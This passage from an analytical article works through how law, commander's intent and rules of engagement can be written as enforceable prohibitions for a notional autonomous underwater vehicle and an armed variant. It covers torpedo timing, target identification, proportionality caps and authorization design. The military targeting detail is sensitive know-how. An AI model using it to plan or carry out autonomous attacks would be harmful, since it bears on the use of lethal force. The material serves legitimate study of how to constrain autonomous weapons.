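Requiring an attack to be complete by a given time is stricter than requiring it to begin by then. Suppose an armed variant of the notional vehicle must complete any attack by 18:00, and its torpedo runs for up to 10 minutes. The vehicle must not fire after 17:50. The area limit must also cover the torpedo, which travels 6.7 nautical miles in 10 minutes at 40 knots. A torpedo fired eastward from the edge of the operating area could enter the foreign territorial sea even if the vehicle stayed out.

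The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the notional vehicle in its basic form. The vehicle's planners would have to adopt the rule voluntarily, which seems sensible because an unarmed vehicle can also stay too long or go too far.

An earlier version of the directive, from 2012, defined an "unintended engagement" to include collateral damage beyond what was consistent with the law of war, rules of engagement and commander's intent, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Lawful harm could therefore count as unintended if it went beyond the rules of engagement or the commander's intent, so a vehicle that meets only the legal limits may not do what its commander wants.

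### Declared operating conditions for civilian vehicles

Civilian engineers do something similar when they declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The definition in SAE International's J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation, includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and type of road. The UN's Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, at first allowed the system to drive only at up to 60 kilometers per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometers per hour. When the car is about to leave its permitted conditions, the system asks the driver to take over and stops the car if the driver does not respond. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must reach a safe stop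 by itself, which makes it a closer match for the underwater vehicle.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous surface ships in May 2026. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), invites governments to apply the code voluntarily from July 1, 2026. Under its road map, IMO plans to bring a mandatory version into force on January 1, 2032, after collecting data for several years, but it may revise that date.

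The code sets limits at two levels. Each autonomous function has its own operational design domain, based on a risk assessment using methods such as STPA, which the code lists, and should be able to detect whether it is operating within that domain. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which covers its area of operations, weather limits, communications coverage, traffic and the division of work between people and software. For instance, an owner might specify a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles.

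What happens next depends on which limit the ship breaks:

- If one function leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue.
- If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state chosen in advance, and avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment while it recovers.
- If the fallback state is not enough, a contingency plan takes over.

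The notional vehicle could use the same scheme. Losing the Doppler log's echo for a few seconds would count as a degraded state, while a longer loss would take the vehicle out of its envelope and trigger the climb to a safe depth.

However, it could not comply with the whole code. The code covers certain cargo ships and excludes warships and naval auxiliaries. It also calls for a human master who can intervene when necessary, and for crew or remote operators who can always take over autonomous functions. Nobody can intervene or take over on a submerged vehicle without a reliable link.

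Operating conditions also differ from restraints because an operational design domain describes where a system works properly, while a restraint describes where someone in authority will allow it to go. The notional vehicle could navigate well in the foreign territorial sea, so it could break the most important rule of its mission while staying within its technical limits. IMO's operational envelope is closer to a restraint because it includes a geographic area, but someone still has to know which places to exclude.

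### Where the method breaks down

The method can't produce a limit for an outcome that nobody mentions. Suppose the commander wants the survey to go unnoticed but never says so, because any submarine captain would assume it. The vehicle surfaces for its 12-hour report in the middle of a fishing fleet, and the crews photograph it. A captain who understood the purpose would have reported late, but the vehicle obeyed the constraint to report on time and broke no prohibition.

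Asking the commander about regrettable successes should uncover some of these assumptions, but probably not all. Turning intent into prohibitions also keeps only part of its value. A human subordinate can use the commander's intent to justify departing from the plan, for example to do something useful that nobody ordered. A vehicle limited to an approved list of tasks will continue its survey line even if its hydrophones pick up a submarine that the commander would have wanted it to follow.

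Limits reflect what planners knew at departure, but conditions can change during the mission. Suppose that an hour after the vehicle dives, the neighboring state announces a live-fire exercise in one corner of the operating area. The operators may not be able to reach the vehicle for another 11 hours, and its survey could take it into that corner before then.

A limit on place can also remain valid after the task no longer makes sense. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has split up to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks, even within the original search area, because the commander approved an attack on a formation. An underwater vehicle may act on an order given weeks earlier, which leaves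 far more time for the situation to change, so the order needs an expiry date.

One remedy is to make permission expire. The notional vehicle might have to stop its survey and start home if it misses three consecutive satellite exchanges, so that it never works for more than about 36 hours on old instructions. This would limit the problem but not remove it, and an adversary could end the mission by jamming the satellite link.

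When operators are in contact with a system, they should find it easier to tighten its limits than to loosen them. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended missions, environments or targets differ enough to fall outside the original approval, unless it belongs to an exempt category. IMO's code similarly calls for repeating the affected part of the risk assessment when a ship's concept of operations changes. Operators can send new coordinates in a short satellite exchange, but that is too brief for the analysis needed to loosen limits.

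Limits that are each acceptable alone can together make a mission impossible. The notional vehicle has to map 95 percent of a 600-square-nautical-mile area, so it can miss no more than 30 square nautical miles. Leaving a one-mile strip along the cable unsurveyed excludes 20. If a planner worried about the border also closes the easternmost mile of the area, that excludes another 20. Either limit alone would leave almost 97 percent of the area available, but together they leave 93 percent, which is too little for the mission to succeed.

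Extra caution about time has a similar effect. If the vehicle has to leave on day 22 instead of day 26, it can cover at most 547 square nautical miles, or 91 percent of the area. Planners therefore have to check all the limits together against the positive requirements. If the limits conflict with the requirements, the commander has to accept a smaller map, a longer mission or more risk. Engineers should not quietly relax a limit instead.

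## How legal review turns rules of law into limits on use

A commander can relax a limit that comes from mission analysis, such as the departure on day 26, but not one that comes from law. Military lawyers identify the legal limits, first when a state develops or buys a weapon and again when a force plans a mission with it.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state, and states rarely publish their reviews.

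The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still reviews weapons under its own rules, which date from 1974. Lawyers in the military service buying the weapon conduct the review, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) reports that, as of 2021, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed this extra approval.

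A review before development is useful because engineers can still change the design cheaply, though the reviewer has only a description of it. A second review before fielding lets the reviewer use test results. Design changes are expensive by then, so a limit on use is often the easier remedy.

Such limits come from the phrase "in some or all circumstances." Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so a reviewer can approve a weapon on condition that forces use it only in certain ways. Some treaties already set such conditions. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also bans torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target. Both rules concern weapons that nobody can call back, and a tester can check compliance with either.

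Most conditions need more translation. Suppose a navy submits an armed variant of the notional vehicle, which would recognize enemy warships by the sound of their machinery and attack them with a torpedo. In tests, the software mistakes one merchant ship in 200 for a warship in open water, but one in 20 where several ships are close together and their sounds overlap. The reviewer might approve the weapon for open water only. The legal opinion and the resulting prohibitions could look like this:

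| Condition in the legal opinion | Prohibition for the vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| Use the weapon only against the types of warship covered by the tests | The vehicle shall not attack a contact that does not match an approved type |
| Do not use the weapon in crowded waters | The vehicle shall not attack while it detects more than three other vessels within 10 nautical miles |
| Submit retrained recognition software for a new review | The vehicle shall not attack while running a software version that the reviewer has not approved |

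The engineers interpreted the lawyer's word "crowded" as three vessels, so the reviewer should confirm that this number matches what the lawyer meant. Even if it does, the hydrophones would miss a fishing boat drifting with its engine off. The condition also has to be in the vehicle's software, not just the operating manual.

Software that learns during a mission could change after its review. Lundgren and Wood argue in a draft, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that a weapon able to alter its own program in real time almost certainly could not undergo the testing it needs before fielding. A reviewer could therefore forbid any change to the recognition software between departure and return.

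The basic notional vehicle carries no weapon. States differ on whether Article 36 covers equipment that only gathers intelligence, so the vehicle might never get a weapons review. Its legal limits would then come from the lawyer who advises the commander on the mission plan.

### Which rules a vehicle can apply

Some legal rules lose more of their meaning than others when engineers write them as prohibitions. A rule based on a boundary on a chart loses little, but a rule that protects hospitals or surrendering soldiers depends on recognizing them, and a rule that compares civilian harm with military advantage requires judgment.

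Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state may claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles from its baseline, which usually follows the low-water line along the coast. Foreign ships may pass through it if their passage is "innocent", which excludes surveying and gathering intelligence. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface there and show their flag. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law.

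Two prohibitions follow for the notional vehicle:

- The vehicle shall not operate its mapping sonar or record with its hydrophones in the territorial sea of another state without that state's consent.
- The vehicle shall not travel submerged in the territorial sea of another state without that state's consent.

The commander's restraint is stricter because it keeps the vehicle out altogether, but the legal limits still matter if a current carries the vehicle across the line. The vehicle should then stop recording and stay on the surface, even though it is also meant to stay hidden.

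The coordinates leave out some of the law. Some states draw baselines that others reject, so engineers need to know whose baselines to use. The usual view is that submarines may pass submerged through straits used for international navigation, even where the water belongs to a coastal state. A map of forbidden areas therefore needs to note which rules apply in each area.

States may also disagree about which activities are allowed in the operating area. It starts 6 nautical miles beyond the foreign territorial sea, so it probably lies within the neighboring state's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the baseline. Foreign scientists need that state's consent for marine research there. The United States holds that military surveys do not need consent, while China and some other states disagree. The commander has to choose which interpretation the vehicle will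 follow, because more accurate navigation can't settle the disagreement.

**Protected status.** The law of war prohibits attacks on hospital ships, people who are surrendering, and shipwrecked sailors. "Shall not attack a hospital ship" is a poor instruction for a submerged vehicle, because hospital ships are marked by white hulls and red crosses, which hydrophones can't detect. States must notify their enemies of a hospital ship's name and description before using it, so planners could load the ship's known sound into the vehicle, alongside any no-strike list. But a recording made at one speed may not match the ship at another speed or after a repair.

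As with the approved list of tasks, it is safer to reverse the rule. If the vehicle shall not attack anything unless it matches an approved type of warship, it does not have to recognize every protected ship. Additional Protocol I supports this approach on land by requiring that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. The drawback is that the vehicle will pass up some lawful targets.

Reversing the rule doesn't help when a lawful target gains protection. A warship may sound the same after it surrenders as it did before. If its crew signals surrender by radio or by lowering the flag, the submerged vehicle probably won't detect the signal. The vehicle can't apply "shall not attack a ship that has surrendered" by itself, so the limit has to be on where and when it may attack. For example, the commander could permit attacks only during the first hour of a battle, when surrender is unlikely.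 That would reduce the risk of attacking a surrendered ship but not remove it.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule provides no formula for comparing the two, but a commander can make the comparison in advance for one kind of target and use the result to set a cap on expected civilian harm.

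Suppose the commander judges that sinking an ammunition ship would be worth the deaths of up to 15 civilian crew, because its cargo would reach the front within days. The resulting prohibition might be that the vehicle shall not attack an ammunition ship if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds 15. The vehicle can't see how many crew are aboard, so it would have to use a figure for the type of ship. Two weeks later, the fighting might have moved elsewhere and the cargo might no longer matter. Fifteen civilian deaths could then be excessive, but the vehicle would still apply the same cap.

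A cap therefore records the result of a comparison but not the reasons for it. Planners can reduce this problem by making the cap expire early and applying it only to the target and area the commander considered. Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make the comparison at the time of the attack.

### The limit on sensitive infrastructure

Fasano and Silva suggest a limit on interaction with sensitive infrastructure. An engineer writing that limit needs to know which infrastructure and what kinds of interaction it covers. For the notional vehicle, part of the answer is in the law on submarine cables.

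In peacetime, an 1884 convention on submarine telegraph cables and the modern law of the sea require states to punish anyone who breaks or damages a cable in international waters, on purpose or through culpable negligence. Neither forbids a vehicle from passing over a working cable. The 1884 convention sets two distances, but only for work on cables. Other vessels must keep at least one nautical mile from a ship repairing a cable, and a quarter of a nautical mile from buoys that mark a cable during laying or after a break.

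These duties apply to vessels that can see the ship's signals or the buoys. A submerged vehicle can't see either, so planners should check for announced cable work before departure and close the surrounding area. They also have to choose the distance from the working cable themselves. The one-mile strip from the earlier example, half a mile on each side of the charted cable, can serve here too. The limit then has two parts:

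- The vehicle shall not anchor, rest on the seabed or release equipment within half a nautical mile of the charted cable.
- The vehicle shall not enter an area that the mission plan marks as closed for cable work.

The first part still lets the vehicle cross the cable at a safe height. It rules out settling on the bottom as a safe state near the cable, though doing so elsewhere might save battery power. The ban on descending with an invalid altitude reading came from hazard analysis, but it also has legal value because a court could find it negligent to let a vehicle dive toward a charted cable without a working height sensor.

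The law of the sea makes an exception for people who damage a cable while trying to save their lives or their ships, provided they took the necessary precautions. Nobody's life is at stake on an uncrewed vehicle, and its owner might have trouble relying on the exception just to save equipment. It is simpler to leave the exception out of the prohibition and accept that the vehicle may be lost.

War changes some of these rules:

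| Subject | In peace | In armed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine cables | States must punish deliberate or negligent damage | A cable can be a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage; attackers should take care to spare cables that also serve neutral states |
| Surfacing in a foreign territorial sea | Submarines and other underwater vehicles must surface | The rule still protects neutral states, but not an enemy |
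| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | The coastal state's own laws protect them | Parties to Additional Protocol I may not attack them if this could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses, with narrow exceptions |

A vehicle that left in peacetime may not receive word that a war has started. It should keep its peacetime limits until it receives a verified order to change them. For cables and foreign waters, these limits are stricter than the wartime ones, and the unarmed vehicle would not break the law of armed conflict by continuing to avoid a cable that its own side may lawfully attack.

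Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, which protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, matters mainly for the armed variant. It also protects nearby military targets if attacking them could have the same effect as attacking the installations themselves. It covers attacks from the sea that affect civilians on land, such as a torpedo fired toward the seawater intake of a coastal nuclear station.

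Engineers can mark each installation on the chart and forbid the vehicle from firing whenever the torpedo could reach one. Because the torpedo has a range of 6.7 nautical miles, its forbidden area must be much larger than the vehicle's. An installation can lose its special protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The people who can authorize an attack, rather than the vehicle, should decide whether this exception applies.

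The United States does not accept Article 56 as binding and instead applies the general rules on military targets and proportionality to these installations. Two allies could therefore buy the same vehicle and need different prohibitions. Article 56 covers only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Other rules cover oil platforms, pipelines and offshore wind farms, and anyone who wants a blanket limit around them has to add it as a policy choice.

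### Methods for writing legal and ethical rules

Working through the law one rule at a time is slow and can easily miss concerns that no treaty mentions. Stumborg and colleagues at CNA, a research center that advises the US Navy, tried to collect the concerns in one place by reading almost 200 documents. These included military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, papers from groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, and material on facial recognition and loan decisions.

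The team first extracted 4,641 "risk elements". It then removed duplicates and kept only legal or ethical concerns that related to autonomy and were measurable, testable or otherwise actionable. After splitting some entries that combined several ideas, it had 565 questions in 13 groups. The groups include command and control, the presence of protected persons and objects, and the duration and geographic extent of a mission. Specialists in the Department of Defense then checked the list.

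The questions are meant to convert easily into "shall" statements for contracts, or into a checklist for commanders to use before a mission. For example, the group on duration and extent concerns whether a long or wide-ranging mission would invalidate the prior risk assessment. For the notional vehicle, this could become "The vehicle shall not operate outside the area or period covered by its risk assessment."

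Some elements are harder to convert. One concerns the ability to recognize an act of surrender, which would naturally become a positive requirement. Engineers still have to decide what the vehicle must not do if it can't recognize surrender. Only two of the documents mentioned this ability, although it is clearly important in many situations, which shows why the team did not rank its list by how often a concern appeared.

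Cutting concerns that nobody could measure or act on made the list more practical, but it may also have removed some of the hardest ethical questions. Some reviewers objected to entries that contradicted their own organization's position. The team kept those entries because it wanted a full collection of concerns and had no authority to settle the disputes. A program therefore can't adopt all 565 questions unchanged. The team recommended that the department maintain an official version. The study did not measure whether vehicles built with the list behave better.

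Another option is to write rules with explicit exceptions. A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule specifies what a system should do in a given situation "unless" some other condition holds. Beverley Townsend and colleagues described the method in 2022, using a care robot as their example. The robot should open the curtains when its user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should explain why it won't. If the user is very distressed, it may open them anyway.

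To write such rules, the team first links general principles such as privacy and autonomy to things the robot can do. Specialists in law, ethics and other fields then look for situations in which a simple rule would give a bad result and add an exception for each, so ethical assessment directly shapes the requirements.

The notional vehicle's mapping sonar, for example, could disturb whales. An ethicist might object even where no law applies, which could lead to this requirement: "When a survey line begins, the vehicle shall start the mapping sonar, unless it has detected whale calls in the last 30 minutes, in which case it shall wait." The "unless" clause contains a prohibition, which the vehicle can apply because its hydrophones can detect the calls.

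Researchers have also built software that checks a set of SLEEC rules for conflicts and redundancy, but it can't supply an exception that none of the specialists considered. Most of the researchers' examples are civilian robots, so the method's value for a naval vehicle is still uncertain. Rules for weighing harm also remain difficult, because an exception such as "unless the harm is excessive" still requires a judgment about what is excessive.

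With both methods, people write the rules before the mission. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose checking an AI system's actions against legal documents while it runs. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, an independent registry would link each AI system to a person or organization legally responsible for it. Software-readable legal instruments, cryptographically tied to the system, would set out its authority. At each action, the architecture would evaluate those instruments together with the legislation, regulations and court decisions then in force.

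The architecture is mainly for AI agents that act for companies and governments, but it also covers autonomous vehicles and weapons. For defense, Blycha and colleagues propose treating the mission plan as one of these legal instruments. This could make it easier to trace each permission to a responsible person.

Underwater, the notional vehicle could use only the copy of the law and the mission plan it received at its last contact. The law would seldom change within 12 hours, but an order withdrawing the vehicle's authority might arrive too late. The proposal is also untested. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation, a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks as open questions, and include drafting and defense use among the architecture's limits.

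### Proposed international limits

States have been discussing common limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. An earlier report by the treaty's expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, already called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft dated December 18, 2025, went into more detail. Several of its proposed measures could become prohibitions for an armed vehicle:

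- **Scale of the operation:** limits on target types, duration, geographic area and the number of attacks the weapon can make autonomously.
- **Place and target:** operation only within a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.
- **Changes to the mission:** no significant change to mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention, including through real-time learning.
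- **Ending the operation:** timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself.

The limit on the number of attacks supplements the time and area limits in US Directive 3000.09. If recognition software mistakes one type of merchant ship for a warship, it may do so every time it meets that type. A cap of two attacks between contacts with an operator would stop the armed variant after two ships, even if nobody had detected the fault. An operator would have difficulty deactivating the weapon under water, so the vehicle would need to disable it automatically after a set time.

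The draft also proposed a firmer rule that would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. In practice, commanders would need limits on time, place and targets to show that they could anticipate the effects. The draft also called for legal reviews and a check of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, which could include retraining the recognition software.

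The limits in the December draft were not final. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that on September 4, 2026, the treaty's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The United Nations' automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. The draft therefore shows what states considered, and engineers should not treat its limits as agreed rules.

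States also interpret the agreed elements differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed definition, which covers systems that can find, choose and attack targets on their own "in a way that results in loss of life". They consider it too broad because even a weapon designed to hit only objects can kill people with falling debris. The definition would cover the notional vehicle's armed variant, which could sink a crewed warship, but not the unarmed variant.

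On November 21, 2026, the member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" on these weapons. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to an AFP report, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

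Any decision needs consensus, and Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Binding limits may therefore take longer than two years or never be adopted. A program designing an armed vehicle now could still make target types, operating time, area and number of attacks adjustable before each mission, so that a later rule would require new settings instead of a new design.

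## How rules of engagement limit the authority to use force

Someone has to choose the target types, operating times, areas and numbers of attacks for each operation, and military forces issue many of these settings as rules of engagement. Most real rules are secret, but two public texts show what they contain. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists numbered rules that any state can adapt. The US Standing Rules of Engagement date from June 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with many passages removed. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, still covered the 2005 text. The US Naval War College publishes the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, which is similar to the Sanremo handbook.

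Some of these rules are close to a form that software could use. Sanremo rule 50B forbids a force to come within a specified distance of a specified area, and the drafter fills in the distance and the area. The US text uses numbered measures in the same way. Its sample message about a fictional border conflict lists measure 257 with the entry "50 NM", which requires US forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles from both countries' coasts.

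Rules of engagement must stay within the law, but they can be stricter than the law because they also reflect policy. Cole and colleagues give the example of a commander who forbids any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians, even where the law on proportionality would allow it. A commander can also order a force to disable a target instead of destroying it. Commanders can relax only the policy limits, so engineers should record whether each prohibition comes from law or policy and who may change it.

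### What the rules contain

Rules of engagement allow force on two main grounds, the target's conduct and its status. Based on conduct, a force may defend itself against a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). Based on status, the US rules allow US forces to attack an enemy force once the proper authority has declared it hostile, without waiting for it to do anything threatening.

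People confuse permission to use force based on a person's conduct, as in self-defense, with permission based on the person's status as a member of a hostile force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), imprecise definitions in the US standing rules of engagement helped lead many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers to believe that self-defense was their legal basis for using force in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. An engineer who translates the rules for a vehicle should keep the two permissions separate, because the vehicle would need different evidence for each.

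The right of self-defense was written with people in mind. *Response to Questions asked during the Informational Hearing*, which followed a September 2025 hearing before Oregon legislators, lists rules for the use of force that give individual self-defense to "a SOLDIER" and let "a COMMANDER" limit it. An uncrewed vehicle is neither a soldier nor a commander. A lone vehicle defending itself would arguably fall under the Sanremo menu's separate series of rules for protecting property when no life is at risk, which includes an option that bans force altogether.

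The simplest prohibition for the armed variant of the notional vehicle is "The vehicle shall not use force to protect itself." The vehicle could still dive, turn away or surface, but an adversary could capture or sink it without a fight. The commander of a nearby crewed warship might decide to treat an attack on the vehicle as a hostile act.

Rules of engagement can also specify how a force must identify a target before attacking. The Sanremo menu lists 13 means of identification, including sight, radio systems that distinguish friend from foe, passive acoustic analysis, magnetic signature, and the origin and behavior of a contact's track. Drafters can require a certain number or combination of them. Few work under water. If the rules require visual identification, which includes looking through a periscope, a submerged vehicle without a periscope can never attack. If they require two means,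 a vehicle might appear to comply by using acoustic analysis and track behavior, but if both come from the same hydrophones, they protect against error less than the rule's author probably intended.

An air defense unit's weapons control status sets how sure it must be of an aircraft's identity before firing. Under "weapons free", the unit may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a formal order. An unidentified aircraft is therefore a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". An underwater vehicle meets many contacts it can't identify, so operating it under "weapons free" would be dangerous anywhere that neutral ships or friendly submarines might pass.

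A no-strike list names objects that a force may not attack. A restricted target list names lawful targets that it may attack only under certain conditions, such as leaving a nearby power line intact. The model targeting checklist by Cole and colleagues stops the attack if the target is on either list. Stopping in both cases suits a vehicle out of contact, which can check whether a target is listed but would need a person to interpret an unusual condition.

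Commanders can reserve the authority to put a rule into effect. In the Sanremo system, such a "retained" rule does not take effect until the named commander releases it, either case by case or for a stated period, area or mission. The US rules number their measures by the level of approval required. Measures 001 to 099 need approval from the Secretary of Defense, and those in the 100s need approval from a combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region or field. Subordinate commanders may use most of the others unless a superior withholds them.

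In both systems, subordinates may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. The vehicle may therefore do only what every level allows. For example, if the national rules permit attacks on warships and submarines, and the force commander permits attacks only on submarines, the vehicle may attack only submarines.

### Limits on an unarmed vehicle

Rules of engagement also cover acts that involve no force, so they matter for the basic notional vehicle too. The Sanremo menu includes rules on entering an area, approaching another force, shadowing it, tracking a submarine, inspecting or seizing property, and using active sensors.

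An active sensor sends out a signal and detects the echo. One Sanremo option permits active sensors and another prohibits them, perhaps so that a force can stay hidden or avoid provoking someone. A drafter thinking of a warship's search sonar could easily choose the ban without realizing how it would affect an underwater vehicle. The vehicle's mapping sonar, Doppler log and forward-looking sonar are all active sensors, so if it followed the ban literally, it could not survey, measure its height above the seabed or detect obstacles ahead.

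The drafter should therefore name the equipment and the circumstances. A workable version might read, "The vehicle shall not operate the mapping sonar within 10 nautical miles of a detected warship." Acoustic specialists would have to judge whether the Doppler log's pulses are quiet enough to allow near a warship. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* urges military lawyers to learn about the weapons and forces they advise on, and asks that lawyers and operators "speak the same language". For an autonomous vehicle, engineers have to take part in those discussions too.

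Seizing an object is a more serious step. The notional vehicle has no arm, but a version with one might find another state's listening device on the seabed and classify it as worth collecting. Under the US standing rules, state-owned property at sea still belongs to that state unless the state explicitly abandons it. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel took a US Navy underwater glider from the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later after an American protest. To avoid a similar dispute, a program could require that the vehicle shall not move, damage or take any object unless its mission plan lists that object.

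### Turning permissions into a default ban

The Sanremo system is restrictive. If the rules for an operation do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority to take it, apart from self-defense and ordinary rights of navigation. By contrast, a list of prohibitions allows whatever it does not name.

Suppose the rules permit attacks on Country X's warships in a certain area. An engineer might translate this into four prohibitions: the vehicle shall not attack merchant ships, hospital ships, neutral warships, or anything outside the area. If the vehicle then meets an ocean research ship inside the area, none of the four prohibitions forbids an attack, even though the rules never permitted one.

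The Department of Defense, by contrast, calls the US standing rules "fundamentally permissive", meaning that commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic for their mission unless a measure restricts it or it needs higher approval. The rules leave other choices to the commander's discretion, and the Department warns in the same text that rules of engagement "can never substitute for their sound judgment". A vehicle can't supply that judgment. Permissive rules might seem easier to load into a vehicle because they look more like a list of prohibitions, but copying them into software removes the judgment that made it safe to be permissive. The same document also contains separate, stricter rules for operations on US territory, where weapons and tactics that the rules do not approve need the Secretary of Defense's permission.

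For either system, the repair is to start with a complete ban on force and lift it only for a stated case:

- The vehicle shall not use force unless a valid authorization covers the action.

"Valid" needs a definition, as "invalid" did for the altitude reading. An authorization might have to state:

- the weapon and the types of target;
- the area, with start and end times;
- the required means of identification;
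- the maximum number of attacks;
- the commander who issued it, and proof that the message is genuine.

If any item is missing, out of date or unknown, the ban stays in force. The rule "may attack if A, B and C are true" becomes "shall not attack unless A, B and C are all known to be true". The conditions must be known to be true because a vehicle will often be unable to tell whether they are. The Sanremo targeting checklist already follows this pattern for people. Its first question is whether the attacker has authority, and an answer of "no" ends the process.

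The default ban also lets the requirements baseline stay fixed while the rules of engagement change. Fasano and Silva want the governance software to enforce the same constraints however the mission software changes. Rules of engagement, however, are meant to change, and the Sanremo handbook includes message formats for requesting, approving and implementing new ones. A program could put the ban in the baseline and treat each authorization as mission data. Operators could then issue a new authorization without changing a requirement, provided it stays within the weapons, targets and conditions that the legal review and testing covered.

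A submerged vehicle can't ask for approval case by case, so the commander has to release a retained rule in advance, for a limited time. Suppose the armed variant surfaces every 12 hours and receives an authorization that lasts until the next contact. If the commander changes their mind an hour later, the vehicle could still attack for another 11 hours. A three-hour authorization would cut that to two hours, but the vehicle could then attack for only a quarter of each cycle. Someone in authority has to choose the duration, because no calculation can determine how much a missed target matters compared with an attack the commander no longer wants.

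An adversary that captured the vehicle might read the authorizations stored on board. Rules for real operations usually have the same security classification as the operation's plan, so the vehicle should carry only the settings it needs for the current period and erase them when they expire.

### Translating one invented rule

The following rule is invented, but its parts resemble entries in the Sanremo menu: "From 06:00 to 18:00, the vehicle may attack a Country X submarine inside Area Bravo that shows hostile intent toward the convoy, after identifying it by two means. The force commander retains this rule."

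| Term in the rule | Condition for the vehicle | Can the vehicle read it directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 06:00 to 18:00 | The clock shows a time between 06:00 and 17:50, which leaves 10 minutes for the torpedo's run | Yes |
| The force commander retains this rule | A genuine release message is stored and has not expired | Yes |
| Inside Area Bravo | The submarine's estimated position is inside the coordinates, with a margin for error | Partly: hydrophones give a direction, and the software has to work out the distance |
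| Country X submarine | The sound matches an approved type of submarine | **No:** sound can indicate the type, but not the owner |
| Identified by two means | The acoustic match and the history of the track both point to Country X | **No:** both are inferences, possibly from the same hydrophones |
| Shows hostile intent | None that is reliable | **No** |

Even a perfect acoustic match doesn't establish the submarine's nationality, because several navies operate the same Russian-built class of diesel submarine. Planners could address this by choosing an area where they are confident there will be no neutral or friendly submarines, but then the rule's safety depends on their intelligence about the area, which the vehicle can't check.

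Hostile intent is the most difficult term. Cole and colleagues define it through capability and intention, and the vehicle can estimate only the first. They list possible signs, such as closing within weapon range, taking up an attack profile or failing to respond to a warning, but say no checklist can determine hostile intent. The Department of Defense likewise holds that no list of actions will define it in every case. The department also notes that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. This leaves a human commander useful room for judgment, but it does not provide a numerical threshold that a programmer could use.

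An engineer could still invent a substitute, such as the submarine coming within five nautical miles of the convoy and turning toward it again after the convoy changes course. The Sanremo handbook suggests changing course to see whether a contact keeps following an attack profile. But a submarine that is only gathering intelligence would behave much the same, and submarines have often trailed foreign warships in peacetime without attacking. The handbook's other methods include calling the contact by radio and firing warning shots. A submerged submarine probably wouldn't hear the call, and the vehicle would have to surface to make it.

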